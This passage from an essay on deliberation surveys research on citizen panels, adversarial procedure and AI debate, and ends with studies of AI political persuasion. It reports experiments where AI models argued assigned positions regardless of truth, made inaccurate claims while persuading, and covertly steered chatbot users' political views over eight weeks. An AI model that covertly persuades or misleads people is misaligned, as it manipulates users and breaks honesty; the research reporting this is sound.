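The experiment by Li and colleagues gives a better idea of how much timing matters. They randomly assigned 1,173 people to spend seven minutes in one of three ways before the group discussion. Some watched an unrelated video. Some wrote down their view, what they knew and what they were assuming, and how an opponent might reason. The rest covered the same points with a chatbot instructed not to take sides. Everyone rated their opinion on a seven-point scale before and after these seven minutes, and again after the discussion.

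| Before the discussion | Changed their answer before talking | Average change before talking | Average change from start to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched an unrelated video | 17% | 0.24 | 0.79 |
| Reflected in writing | 23% | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Reflected with the chatbot | 30% | 0.42 | 0.73 |

During the discussion, opinions moved by an average of 0.70 points in the group that watched the video, nearly three times as much as before it, and by 0.55 points in the chatbot group. The two stages add up to more than the total change because some people changed their minds and then changed back. By the end, people in all three groups had moved about equally far from where they started.

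Reflection and discussion seem to have partly replaced each other here. People who had thought about the issue with the chatbot had less left to change when they began to talk. The Bloomfield jurors, too, may have changed little in their discussion because they had already done most of their thinking. The comparison is loose because participants in the experiment read a short briefing before giving their first opinion, so the figures leave out any effect of the briefing. Every group also went on to a discussion, so the experiment can't show where people would have ended up by reflecting alone.

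People who wrote by themselves ended up with slightly more extreme opinions than those who had watched the video, as Mercier would predict for people reasoning alone. People who had talked to the chatbot said they understood the other side's reasons better. Their later discussions also scored higher for quality, with 62% of the chatbot groups scoring above the typical video group. This improvement appeared only in groups whose members disagreed. The researchers do not treat a change of opinion, or the lack of one, as a sign of accuracy, because people might have weighed the arguments well or been steered by the chatbot.

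### Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review

Oregon's citizens can put a proposed law on the ballot by petition. Voters then decide on measures that may be long and technical, and they get most of their information from the two campaigns. In 2010, the state began asking panels of citizens to examine some of these measures before the vote, in a process called the Citizens' Initiative Review.

For each review, organisers choose about two dozen voters at random, balancing the panel by characteristics such as age, party and where they live. Over several days, the panel hears from the campaigns for and against the measure, and questions both the campaigns and independent experts. Moderators help the members discuss what they have heard. The members then write a one-page statement of the facts they consider most reliable and important, and the best arguments on each side. The state prints this statement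 in the official pamphlet it sends to voters.

One of the first panels considered Measure 73, which set a minimum sentence of 25 years for certain repeat sex offenders and increased the penalties for repeated drunk driving. Supporters had an easy case to make, since few voters sympathise with either kind of offender. The panel found, among other things, that the 25-year minimum could apply to defendants as young as 15. Twenty-one of the panel's 24 members opposed the measure.

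John Gastil, Katherine Knobloch and colleagues tested the effect of the panel's statement in an online experiment with Oregon voters who had not yet read the pamphlet. They randomly assigned voters to read the statement, different official material or nothing. Those who read the statement knew more about the measure and were much less likely to support it. The measure still passed with about 57% of the vote, partly because many voters never saw the statement.

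Gastil's team ran similar experiments on later measures. They asked voters whether factual claims about each measure were true, and those who had read the panel's statement generally answered more accurately. Kristinn Már and Gastil found that reading a statement could improve voters' knowledge even when the facts didn't suit their side. This is encouraging after the death penalty experiment, in which students judged studies more harshly if they disliked the findings. But a voter can accept an unwelcome fact about a law's cost and still find reasons to discount it when deciding how to vote.

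Unlike the Dallas and Bloomfield studies, these experiments compared people's beliefs with correct answers. The questions were about facts, such as what a measure would change, and not whether it deserved to pass. Because they covered information in the statement, they partly tested whether people had read it carefully and trusted it. If the panel had got a fact wrong, careful readers would have learned the mistake.

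In the review, the campaigns persuade, the panel evaluates their claims and argues about them internally, and the other voters read the result and decide without having to discuss it. This is close to Bouricius's scheme, in which a small body spends a long time preparing a bill and a much larger jury votes on it in silence. The Oregon experiments show that voters can learn from work others do for them. They also suggest that discussion can be used to check the advocates' claims before the people with the final vote hear them, a use that Sutherland's plan leaves out.

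The experiments did not test whether the panel needed to talk. Its members might have picked out equally useful facts by listening to both campaigns and then each submitting a list. The experiments also do not show how much the review would help elsewhere. *The Lessons and Limitations of Experiments in Democratic Deliberation* (Gastil, 2018) warns that the growing number of evaluations of individual forums has not yet given a clear picture of how deliberation works in different political settings or on a larger scale.

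### Do people's preferences match their reasons?

In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) tried to compare 19 forums on different subjects, including the Bloomfield Track jury, with a single measure they call the Deliberative Reason Index. The index measures whether people who agree about the considerations behind a decision also agree, to a similar extent, about what to do.

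To calculate it, researchers ask each participant to arrange about 20 to 40 statements from "most agree" to "most disagree" and to rank the policy options. For the Bloomfield Track, the statements included claims that erosion from the road was permanently damaging the reef and that everyone in Queensland was better off for having the road. For every pair of participants, the researchers then calculate two correlations, one for how similarly they arranged the statements and one for how similarly they ranked the options. A correlation of 1 means two people gave the same order, and −1 means they gave opposite orders.

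Suppose Ann ranks five options for the road, from best to worst: close it, repair its worst spots, leave it alone, upgrade it to a better dirt road, or surface it with bitumen. Ben's ranking is the same except that he puts repairs ahead of closure. The usual formula for comparing rankings gives a correlation of 0.9. If their views on the statements also have a correlation of about 0.9, they are consistent as a pair. If that correlation is only 0.1, they want nearly the same thing for largely unrelated reasons, and one of them may not have worked out what their own beliefs imply.

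The index rises when these pairs of correlations come closer together across the whole group, which does not require anyone to agree. Two people who have opposite beliefs about the road and want opposite policies are just as consistent as two people who agree about everything. Niemeyer and colleagues consider this an advantage because they think good deliberation should help people understand what they disagree about, even if they still disagree.

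The index can also detect members who adopt the majority's preferred option only to fit in. If they keep their different beliefs, the members' preferences will become more alike than their reasons, and the index will fall. It would be less likely to detect the influence of a persuasive expert who gave everyone both a policy and the reasons for it. Niemeyer and colleagues do not expect an expert's framing to raise the index the way deliberation does. But, as with any test of consistency, a false belief that everyone shared would not lower it.

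The index rose in the vast majority of the 19 forums, but by very different amounts. The biggest influence was "group building", in which participants establish at the start how they will work together and treat one another's views. It mattered most when the issue was complex, and groups without it found complex issues harder to handle.

These findings fit the research Tanesini draws on, which found that groups do best when people work hard to understand an issue and care about the common result. They also give some support to Sutherland's view that impartial discussion does not come naturally. Niemeyer and colleagues agree that people's ability to reason together may stay hidden in everyday politics until conditions are right, but they would prepare people to discuss an issue well, whereas Sutherland would ask them to stay silent. However, they compared forums that already differed in many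 ways, so organisers who took more care over group building may also have chosen better moderators or allowed more time.

On complex issues, groups that had done little group building could reason less consistently when organisers planned for their conclusions to affect policy directly, which is awkward for anyone who wants forums to have real power. Participants may become more concerned with getting their preferred result than with understanding the problem, although the index cannot show this. Jurors in Bouricius's and Sutherland's schemes would have even more power, because their votes would make law, but they would have no colleagues to win over before voting.

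## Two opposed advocates before a separate judge

Jurors in Sutherland's and Bouricius's schemes would learn most of what they knew about a bill from advocates for and against it, who might care more about winning than about a correct decision. Economists have worked out when such advocates will reveal the truth anyway. Psychologists have compared hearings run by opposing lawyers with hearings run by a judge, and researchers have recently staged debates on questions with known answers.

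### Why rivals might reveal everything

Suppose a town must decide whether to replace an old bridge or repair it. Three facts favour replacement and two favour repair, and all five are equally important. Each option has an advocate who knows all five facts. The advocates can withhold a fact but can't invent one, because the judge will ask for proof.

1. The advocate for replacement gains from each fact that favours replacement, so she reveals all three.
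2. The advocate for repair reveals the other two for the same reason.
3. The judge has now heard all five facts, and chooses replacement by three to two.

Both advocates hid everything that helped the other side, but the judge still heard it all. She didn't need to wonder what either advocate had left out. If the advocate for repair had been the only one to speak, a judge who just counted the facts she heard would have chosen repair.

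A judge can sometimes learn the truth from a single interested party, but she has to be more suspicious. Suppose a firm hoping to repair the bridge has an inspection report that grades the bridge from A (sound) to D (dangerous), and can choose whether to show the report. A firm with an A will show it. The judge can then infer that a firm showing nothing has a B or worse, so a firm with a B gains by showing its report too. The same reasoning applies to a C, so only a firm with a D stays silent. However, the judge can reason this way only if she knows that the report exists and which grade the firm wants her to believe.

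Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition may be unnecessary when the judge is shrewd and well informed enough. When she is not, competition alone is generally insufficient, but it can make up for much of the shrewdness and knowledge she lacks if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. The underlying condition, as the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica describe it, is that whatever the truth is, at least one participant must want it known.

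Two rivals do not always meet this condition. If two groups of legislators offer a jury competing water bills, and both specify pipes that crack in cold weather, neither advocate will mention the cracks. A speaker defending the existing law, like those the Athenians elected, would mention them. Rivalry also cannot bring out a fact that neither advocate knows.

### Why two advocates might search harder than one investigator

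In the bridge example, the advocates already had the facts. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, considered who would take the trouble to find them. They assumed that nobody can observe how hard an investigator works and that pay can depend only on the final decision.

In a simplified example, a court can award a sum of money to the claimant, award it to the defendant or split it equally between them. A document that helps the claimant exists with probability one half, and so does one that helps the defendant. Anyone who searches for an existing document will find it. If both documents exist, or neither does, the court should split the money.

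A neutral investigator on a fixed fee has no financial reason to search, and a bonus for an equal split would reward him for finding nothing. A bonus for a decision in favour of either party would give him a reason to find one document, but he would then stop, because finding the opposing document would lose him the bonus. His first search has a one in two chance of succeeding, and if it does, there is a one in two chance that the opposing document also exists. Both happen in a quarter of cases, and the court then wrongly gives one party everything.

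Now suppose each party has an advocate who earns more the better her side does. If her document exists, finding it always helps her side, because it turns a defeat into an equal split or an equal split into a victory. As long as the extra pay is worth the effort, both advocates search and the court sees every document that exists.

The advantage comes from the limit on how the court can pay people. If it could pay for each genuine document, a neutral investigator would have a reason to find both documents. So would an investigator who took pride in being thorough. Dewatripont and Tirole's reasoning suggests that Bouricius would need to reward his neutral staff for finding evidence on both sides, as well as punish visible bias.

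### Lies, unequal money and judges who cannot check

If advocates can invent facts, the judge in the bridge case may hear five claims from each side and be unable to tell which are true. Competition may still help, however. In an experiment Cheryl Boudreau and Mathew McCubbins reported in 2008, competing experts made enough truthful statements to improve jurors' decisions, contrary to what critics of adversarial trials would expect.

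Evidence can also become distorted without anyone planning to lie. *Adversary Pretrial Procedures and Testimonial Evidence Effects* describes two studies in which people playing lawyers interviewed witnesses before a hearing. Witnesses tended to slant their testimony towards the side whose lawyer had interviewed them, and this influenced the people judging the case. Lawyers with less manipulative personalities often obtained testimony that hurt their own clients.

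A side that can afford to gather more evidence than its opponent can mislead a judge even when all the evidence is genuine. Suppose a court must value the damage to a house. The correct figure is $50,000, but honest valuers' estimates are spread evenly between zero and $100,000. The claimant shows the court only the highest estimate she obtained, the defendant shows only the lowest he obtained, and the judge takes the midpoint.

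| Estimates obtained by claimant | Estimates obtained by defendant | Claimant's highest, on average | Defendant's lowest, on average | Judge's figure, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | $80,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| 9 | 1 | $90,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 |

When both sides can afford four estimates, their exaggerations cancel out. But if the claimant can afford nine and the other side only one, the judge's figure is $20,000 too high. The judge could correct for this if she knew how many estimates each side had obtained, but the claimant has no reason to mention the eight that were discarded.

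*Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares an adversarial system, in which the judge relies on each side's most favourable evidence, with an inquisitorial one, in which a neutral judge leads the investigation and averages everything he finds. The parties usually know more, but the investigating judge is impartial, and neither system is always better.

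In other models, which system does better depends on how equal the parties are. Habib, Mavroidis and Ziegler (2025), in *Settlement Quality in Adversarial and Inquisitorial Systems*, found that the adversarial system produces better settlements when the parties are evenly matched. Beyond a fairly moderate level of inequality, the judge-led system does better because the judge can limit the bias in what the stronger party presents. Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, found that adversarial criminal trials achieve a given level of justice at a lower cost to society. But in those trials, how much each side investigates depends mainly on what it can afford, so a system in which the state controls the spending may still be better.

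A disadvantage on one side can also encourage the other. *Information Gatekeepers*, by Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey, models two adversaries who pay to gather public evidence. As evidence becomes more expensive for one, that side gathers less and its rival gathers more. People in a laboratory behaved much as the model predicted, making mistakes about 15% of the time. The organisers of a policy jury could give both advocates the same budget, but equal skill would be harder to arrange. Nicias, for example, was a less skilled advocate than Alcibiades when they argued against each other.

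Evenly matched parties may still not tell the judge everything if presenting evidence takes time or money. Emons and Fluet, in *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs*, found that the parties typically hold something back, since a minor fact may not be worth the effort or expense. The judge can sometimes get a better result by barring one party from presenting evidence.

In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi found that letting advocates cross-examine each other makes court decisions worse unless there are suitable safeguards, even though it seems an obvious way to expose what each has hidden. In their model, the cross-examiner tries to convince the court that the opponent has withheld something relevant. This could hurt an honest opponent too, because people can look evasive under hostile questioning.

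### Experiments on trial procedure

In 1972, the psychologist John Thibaut, the law professor Laurens Walker and their colleague Allan Lind tested whether opposing lawyers reduce the effect of prejudice. They gave some participants a bias about the case before presenting the evidence. Participants then got the facts either from two people, one for each side, or from a single person. The bias affected final judgments less when there were two presenters.

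The legal scholar Mirjan Damaška criticised this comparison, arguing that a person who reads out both sides' facts is a poor substitute for a European judge, who can question witnesses and decide what to investigate next. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for having a different speaker present each side's case than for leaving the investigation to the parties.

The same team then studied the search for evidence in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973). People playing lawyers gathered facts, and the experimenters controlled how many favoured each side. Lawyers who represented one party searched especially hard when the early evidence went against their client. This extra searching protects people from a hasty judgment, but it can also mislead the judge, who may hear nearly equal amounts of evidence for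 both sides when the full set of facts clearly favours one.

Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and colleagues tested whether a decisive fact would come out. Two participants had a dispute that one of them deserved to lose, and a third acted as referee. Under the adversarial procedure, the disputants controlled all the questioning and the referee stayed silent until the decision. Under the judge-led procedure, the referee asked the questions and the disputants could speak only as witnesses.

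Which procedure worked better depended on what the disputants knew. When only the one who deserved to lose knew the damaging fact, the referee's questions brought it out more often and led to more accurate decisions. When the opponent had a clue about it, the adversarial procedure did better on both measures. Milgrom and Roberts's reasoning helps explain this second result, because the opponent had both a reason to reveal the fact and some idea of where to look.

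A judge may also have to decide what to infer when neither party proves anything. Shin, in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, found that an arbitrator does better by hearing two interested parties than by investigating alone, even if her own investigation would on average make her as well informed as they are. She does better because she can place the burden of proof on the party more likely to have proof, and count that party's silence as evidence against it.

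Real decision-makers don't seem to draw the inferences Shin's model requires. In Block and Parker's *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (2000), participants did not draw them when the decisive fact stayed hidden, and those in adversarial hearings were more inclined to divide the money equally. If one party deserves all of a $100 prize, an equal division always misallocates $50. A referee who gives everything to the party she thinks is right, and is correct 60% of the time, misallocates $40 on average. In a version published in 2004, Block and Parker reported that the judge-led procedure was more accurate when the decisive fact stayed hidden.

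People may prefer adversarial hearings for reasons other than accuracy. In 1974, Walker, Thibaut and others had students play a business game that led to a mock trial. Students were more satisfied and considered the procedure fairer when each side had its own lawyer, whether they won or lost. This supports hearing both sides on grounds of legitimacy, but it does not show that the verdicts were more often correct.

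Thibaut and Walker drew a similar distinction in a 1978 theory. They recommended giving a neutral third party control over both the evidence and the decision when the aim is to find the truth. For disputes about how to divide something fairly, they thought the parties should control the presentation of evidence. So although their experiments made them the best-known supporters of adversarial trials in psychology, they did not recommend such trials for settling questions of fact.

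### What taking a side does to the advocate

The case for having somebody else decide is stronger if arguing for a side distorts people's own judgment, and legal researchers have found evidence that it does. Spamann (2020) reports in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* that lawyers soon become biased towards the side they represent, and that efforts to correct the bias do not remove it. A review, *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), likewise argues that an adversarial role skews how people interpret evidence and what they believe about a case.

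In an experiment published in 1995 by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues, pairs of students read about a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and tried to negotiate a settlement, one as the claimant and the other as the defendant. 28% of pairs failed to agree when they learned their roles before reading, compared with 6% when they learned them afterwards. Students who knew their roles from the start also differed much more in their predictions of what a real judge would award.

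These findings support Sutherland's third premise, that people who have argued for a view find it harder to judge the arguments about it fairly. But they also suggest that jurors may not need to be kept silent, because hearing all the evidence before arguing about it might prevent much of the bias. In Babcock's experiment, the bias came mostly from reading the evidence with a side already in mind. People in the hidden profile experiments avoided much of the bias when they read all three lists before choosing a candidate.

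### Debates on questions with known answers

In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues published an experiment similar to the bridge example. Judges answered difficult questions about a text they had not read. Two advocates who had read it argued for different answers, one right and one wrong. They could show the judge short quotations from the text, and could leave out awkward passages but not invent any. Judges chose correctly 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard only one advocate, who argued for the right answer half the time. Earlier experiments with shorter debates about difficult texts had found no benefit from hearing both sides.

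Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debates in which judges could not check what the advocates said. The same AI model argued both sides, so the advocates were evenly matched. Across five experiments, 507 people judged claims about unfamiliar subjects in science and technology. For example, they had to say whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s (the correct answer) or had funded research into them and then given up.

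In the main experiment, participants chose one of two statements, read a debate in which each advocate spoke three times, and chose again. Another group instead questioned a single AI advocate, which argued for an assigned statement whether or not it was true.

| | Two opposed advocates | One advocate |
|---|---|---|
| Number of participants | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
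| Changed from wrong to right | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58 and 68 | 57 and 73 |

The improvement after the debate was statistically significant, but the group had started below the 50% expected from guessing, so they had more room to improve. They ended with 53 right answers out of 92, and 92 people guessing at random would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The two groups finished about nine percentage points apart, which could easily happen by chance with so few people.

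The rows showing who changed their minds are a better comparison because they account for each person's initial view. A single advocate corrected mistaken people about as often as a debate did, but misled many more of those who had been right. So the debate's main benefit was protecting correct beliefs. People who heard one advocate also gained more confidence, although as a group they became slightly less accurate.

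Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carried over to related questions, but their experiment can't show whether it did, because nobody answered the related question without first reading a debate. In this separate experiment, 89 people read a debate about one question and then answered a different one on the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, which is not statistically distinguishable from guessing. The researchers point out that this is close to the 57.6% in the main experiment, but the margin of error is so wide that the two groups' true accuracy could differ by more than ten percentage points in either direction.

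Judges may have done worse here than in Michael's experiment because they couldn't check quotations. One of the AI advocates always had to defend a false statement, and could make up reasons for it. The two experiments also used different questions and judges, so the gap between 84% and 57.6% can't be attributed to proof alone.

Opposed advocates also helped people who already had firm views on a subject. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. These judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. The AI advocates could cite sources, and the judges could question them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after 448 sessions of each kind.

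| Judges | Two opposed advocates | One advocate |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 56.0 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |

Sceptics improved after either format, and their final scores showed no statistically significant difference between the two. Debate had a clear advantage only among the mainstream judges, whom a single advocate often talked out of correct answers. The sceptics had started almost as accurate as the others, so their general distrust of official advice had not made them wrong about most of the specific claims.

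A single advocate changed the judge's mind about half the time when it argued for a false answer to a judge who had been right, and about three-quarters of the time when it argued for the true answer to a judge who had been wrong. So the truth was more persuasive than falsehood even without an opposing advocate, but not by enough to make a single advocate safe to rely on.

Even confident judges sometimes changed their minds after a debate. A third of those who had been at least 70% sure of a wrong answer switched to the right one, while 13% of those equally sure of a right answer abandoned it. However, people may find it easier to change their minds about masks than about the death penalty.

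The judges remained overconfident. On the Brier scale that forecasting tournaments use, where lower is better, their final answers scored about 0.46 after debates, only slightly better than the 0.5 they would have got by saying 50% every time. They did considerably worse after hearing one advocate, scoring about 0.67.

### Should the judges talk to one another?

Sutherland expects discussion among jurors to add nothing once they have heard both advocates, whereas Mercier and Landemore expect it to help if the jurors disagree. Carro and colleagues compared 127 people's answers before and after such a discussion. The participants read a debate and answered privately, then met in online chatrooms, usually in groups of two to four. They talked for three to ten minutes, and a neutral coordinator encouraged everyone to take part.

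Before the debate, 52.0% of people were right, and after it 63.0% were. The discussion that followed made people more confident but not more accurate. Average confidence rose from 66 to 71, while the share who were right went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Six people switched from wrong to right during the discussion, and seven switched from right to wrong.

In another experiment, 105 people each read a debate and then chatted with two AI models arguing for opposite answers. Accuracy rose only from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance. Mercier would expect the chats to help, since people could raise their own objections and hear replies.

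The researchers also calculated how groups would have done by voting without any discussion. They formed 72 groups of three from participants who had read the same debate but had not necessarily met. By simple majority, the groups would have been right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

Weighting the votes by confidence produced only two more correct groups than counting them equally, both before and after the debate, which is too few to show that confidence improves the result. The 65.3% accuracy after weighted voting also doesn't prove that voting beats discussion, which ended at 62.2%, because the first figure is for group decisions and the second is for individual answers. By the logic of the Condorcet jury theorem, combining three people's votes would tend to improve accuracy even if discussion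 had no effect. A fair test would compare the majority vote of the same groups before and after they talked.

These results support Sutherland's doubts about adding discussion, but the test was short. Everyone in a group had read the same brief debate, so they had few facts of their own to contribute and little to forget. Jurors may hear days of testimony and discuss it for hours.

Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel published the best-known study of real juries in 1966. They asked American judges how they would have decided roughly 3,500 criminal trials and found that judge and jury agreed in 78% of them. In most of the rest, the jury was more lenient. Some of the verdicts they agreed on may still have been wrong, because a judge and jury can make the same mistake. But when one would convict and the other acquit, one of them must be wrong, so disagreement in 22% of cases means that their error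 rates average at least 11%.

Kalven and Zeisel also reconstructed juries' first votes from interviews. In about nine cases out of ten, the side with a majority in the first vote won. For most of these juries, a secret ballot without discussion would have given the same verdict. But jurors often talk before the first vote, and the study couldn't show whether the minority that occasionally won was right.

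Mock juries show more clearly what happens during discussion. In 1983, Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington reported on 69 juries of 12 people who watched a film of a murder trial. The average juror remembered about 60% of the evidence the researchers asked about, but the members of a typical jury together remembered over 90%. Juries that had to reach a unanimous verdict discussed the case for longer and more thoroughly than those that could decide by majority. When the verdict must be unanimous, the majority has a reason to answer the last few doubters, whom it could otherwise ignore.

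Discussion is less reliable when nobody knows enough to correct a mistake. Phoebe Ellsworth, who studied mock juries in the 1980s, found that they handled the facts fairly well but often misunderstood the law and failed to correct one another. This fits Laughlin and Ellis's conditions for a demonstrable problem. A juror who remembers the testimony can remind the others what a witness said, but a juror who understands the judge's instructions may have no way to prove that their reading is right. A policy jury could reduce this problem by letting its members ask a neutral expert about the law before they vote.

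## One persuader and no opponent

People often hear only one side of a political argument. Someone who watches a campaign advert or asks a chatbot about taxes may hear the case for one conclusion, with nobody there to point out its flaws. If listeners judge arguments well, true claims should still persuade them more often than false ones.

### Discourse failure

The philosopher Guido Pincione and the legal scholar Fernando Tesón doubt that truth has this advantage in politics. Pincione and Tesón (2006), in *Rational Choice and Democratic Deliberation*, describe what they call "discourse failure", in which citizens believe and repeat claims that conflict with reliable social science. They think no realistic amount of deliberation can correct this, for the following reasons:

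1. A single vote almost never decides an election, so a citizen gains almost nothing by finding out which policy is better.
2. Finding out takes time and effort, so most citizens sensibly don't bother.
3. Governments can shift money from some people to others, so politicians and lobbyists profit from public support for policies that favour them.
4. They know that few people will check what they say, so they offer whatever explanation people find easiest to accept, whether or not it is true.

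Suppose one of two policies would make a voter $1,000 better off, and her vote has a one in a million chance of deciding the election. Knowing which policy to vote for is then worth a tenth of a cent to her, which is hardly enough to justify a minute of reading.

One of Pincione and Tesón's examples is the claim that a country needs trade barriers to protect jobs. When imports force a factory to close, everyone can see who lost their job and why. In 2004, advertisers used billboards in North Carolina to ask people whether they had lost their jobs to free trade yet. The opposing argument takes longer to explain. Consumers who pay less for imports can spend more on other things, which creates jobs in more efficient industries. Pincione and Tesón cite economists who conclude that trade raises employment in the long run, but the people who get the new jobs have little reason to connect them with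 trade.

In his review of *Rational Choice and Democratic Deliberation*, Gerry Mackie challenges the first step, arguing that most voters care more about the public interest than about their own. If the better policy is worth $1,000 to each of a million people, a one-in-a-million chance of bringing it about is worth $1,000 to a voter who cares about them all equally. Mackie adds that voters can save effort by finding out which interest groups support a policy, or by judging a government on its results.

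He also doubts that opposition to free trade shows ignorance. A 50-year-old who loses his job and health insurance gains little from knowing that others gained more than he lost. In American polls, the public supported free trade as strongly as opinion leaders did, provided the government helped people who lost their jobs. Some of what Pincione and Tesón count as error may therefore be disagreement about who should bear the costs.

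Mercier's work challenges the fourth step. In a 2020 book, he argued that people are much less gullible than most of us assume, and that attempts at mass persuasion usually fail. Epistemic vigilance takes little effort, so even a citizen with no reason to study trade policy can reject a claim that conflicts with what she knows.

However, vigilance works less well on claims the listener cannot check. Martin's argument for taking line B would have convinced Sarah just as well if he had invented the breakdown on line A.

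### Political conversations with AI

Conversational AI has made it much easier to test whether truth has an advantage. Researchers can have the same AI model argue for either side in thousands of conversations, then check its factual claims.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 77,000 responses in three experiments in the UK. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 AI models instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The experiments covered 707 issues in areas such as healthcare, immigration and tax, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

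The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved people's views 11.8 points further towards its side than those of a control group. In the first experiment, about 40% of the effect of an earlier version of GPT-4o remained a month later. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. This fits Mercier's view that people are easier to persuade when they can raise objections and hear replies, although here the replies came from the persuader.

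The researchers also compared ways of making the models more persuasive:

- Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible.
- Appealing to the listener's moral values did worse than this basic instruction. So did "deep canvassing", a technique that relies on listening sympathetically and exchanging personal experiences.
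- Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average.
- A model built with ten times as much computing power was about 1.6 points more persuasive.

Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. People seem to have responded mainly to the amount of evidence, or of what looked like evidence.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue for leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. A model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the models moved opposing voters by around ten points. These effects were larger than researchers usually find for video adverts, and about a third of the effect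 remained more than a month later.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who were paid to study the issues beforehand. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and the models moved them by 4.6 points more. The models averaged 294 words per reply and the debaters 54. When the researchers made a model write about as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A persuader can therefore gain an advantage just by producing more material, much as the claimant in the house valuation example gained by paying for more estimates.

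All these participants had agreed to a political conversation, which people may seldom do in ordinary life. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 Americans a general-purpose chatbot. For some, it quietly argued against their opinion of a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Others used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

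Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 from the single open conversation. That is a shift of about one percentage point in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, compared with 21 points for the open conversation. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, so some of it might have faded later. But the main limit on quiet persuasion seems to have been lack of opportunity, since 40% of the people assigned to it never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The small effect therefore does not show that these people would have seen through a bad argument.

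### More persuasive but less accurate

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 of the models' claims. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, and it rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than inaccurate. But the most persuasive instruction, which was to use facts and evidence, made some models less accurate. With that instruction, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

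The table shows how four other changes affected persuasion and accuracy. The last three rows are for versions of Meta's Llama models.

| Change | Persuasion, in points | Share of claims that were accurate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Having a second model pick the reply most likely to persuade | +2.3 | −2.2 |
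| Training the model on conversations that had persuaded people | +0.3 | +4.9 |
| Telling the model to invent information | −0.7 | −2.5 |

In the first two rows, persuasion rose as accuracy fell. But in the last two, the changes in persuasion were small enough to be due to chance, so making a model more or less accurate did not by itself clearly change how persuasive it was. Across all the experiments, inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than accurate ones once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Inaccuracy therefore looks more like a by-product of trying to supply more evidence than a cause of persuasion.

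David Rand, who worked on both 2025 studies, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*) that lies are not more compelling than truth. This is only partly reassuring, because the experiment with invented information did not show that lies are less compelling either. The researchers estimated that a model with every feature chosen for persuasion would move people by 15.9 points and make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

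In the election experiments, models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. According to Nature Asia (2025), the political communication researchers Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai pointed out that this happened even though the models were told to be truthful. An honest persuader can still mislead people if some of what it has learned is wrong.

In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, Argyle compares the results with the ideal, associated with Habermas, that people should yield only to the "unforced force of the better argument". The participants came fairly close in one respect, since evidence moved them more than emotional or moral appeals. But the ideal also requires reliable information about several positions, and the participants heard only one side, from a source that was often wrong.

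### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

Evidence can also correct beliefs thought to resist it. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. The AI model GPT-4 Turbo then responded to each person's evidence over three rounds of conversation. A control group discussed an unrelated subject.

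The conversations reduced belief by about 20% on average, so a person who had rated it at 80 out of 100 might end up at about 64. The effect was still there two months later, and even people with deeply held beliefs changed their minds. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims that they checked as true and none as false.

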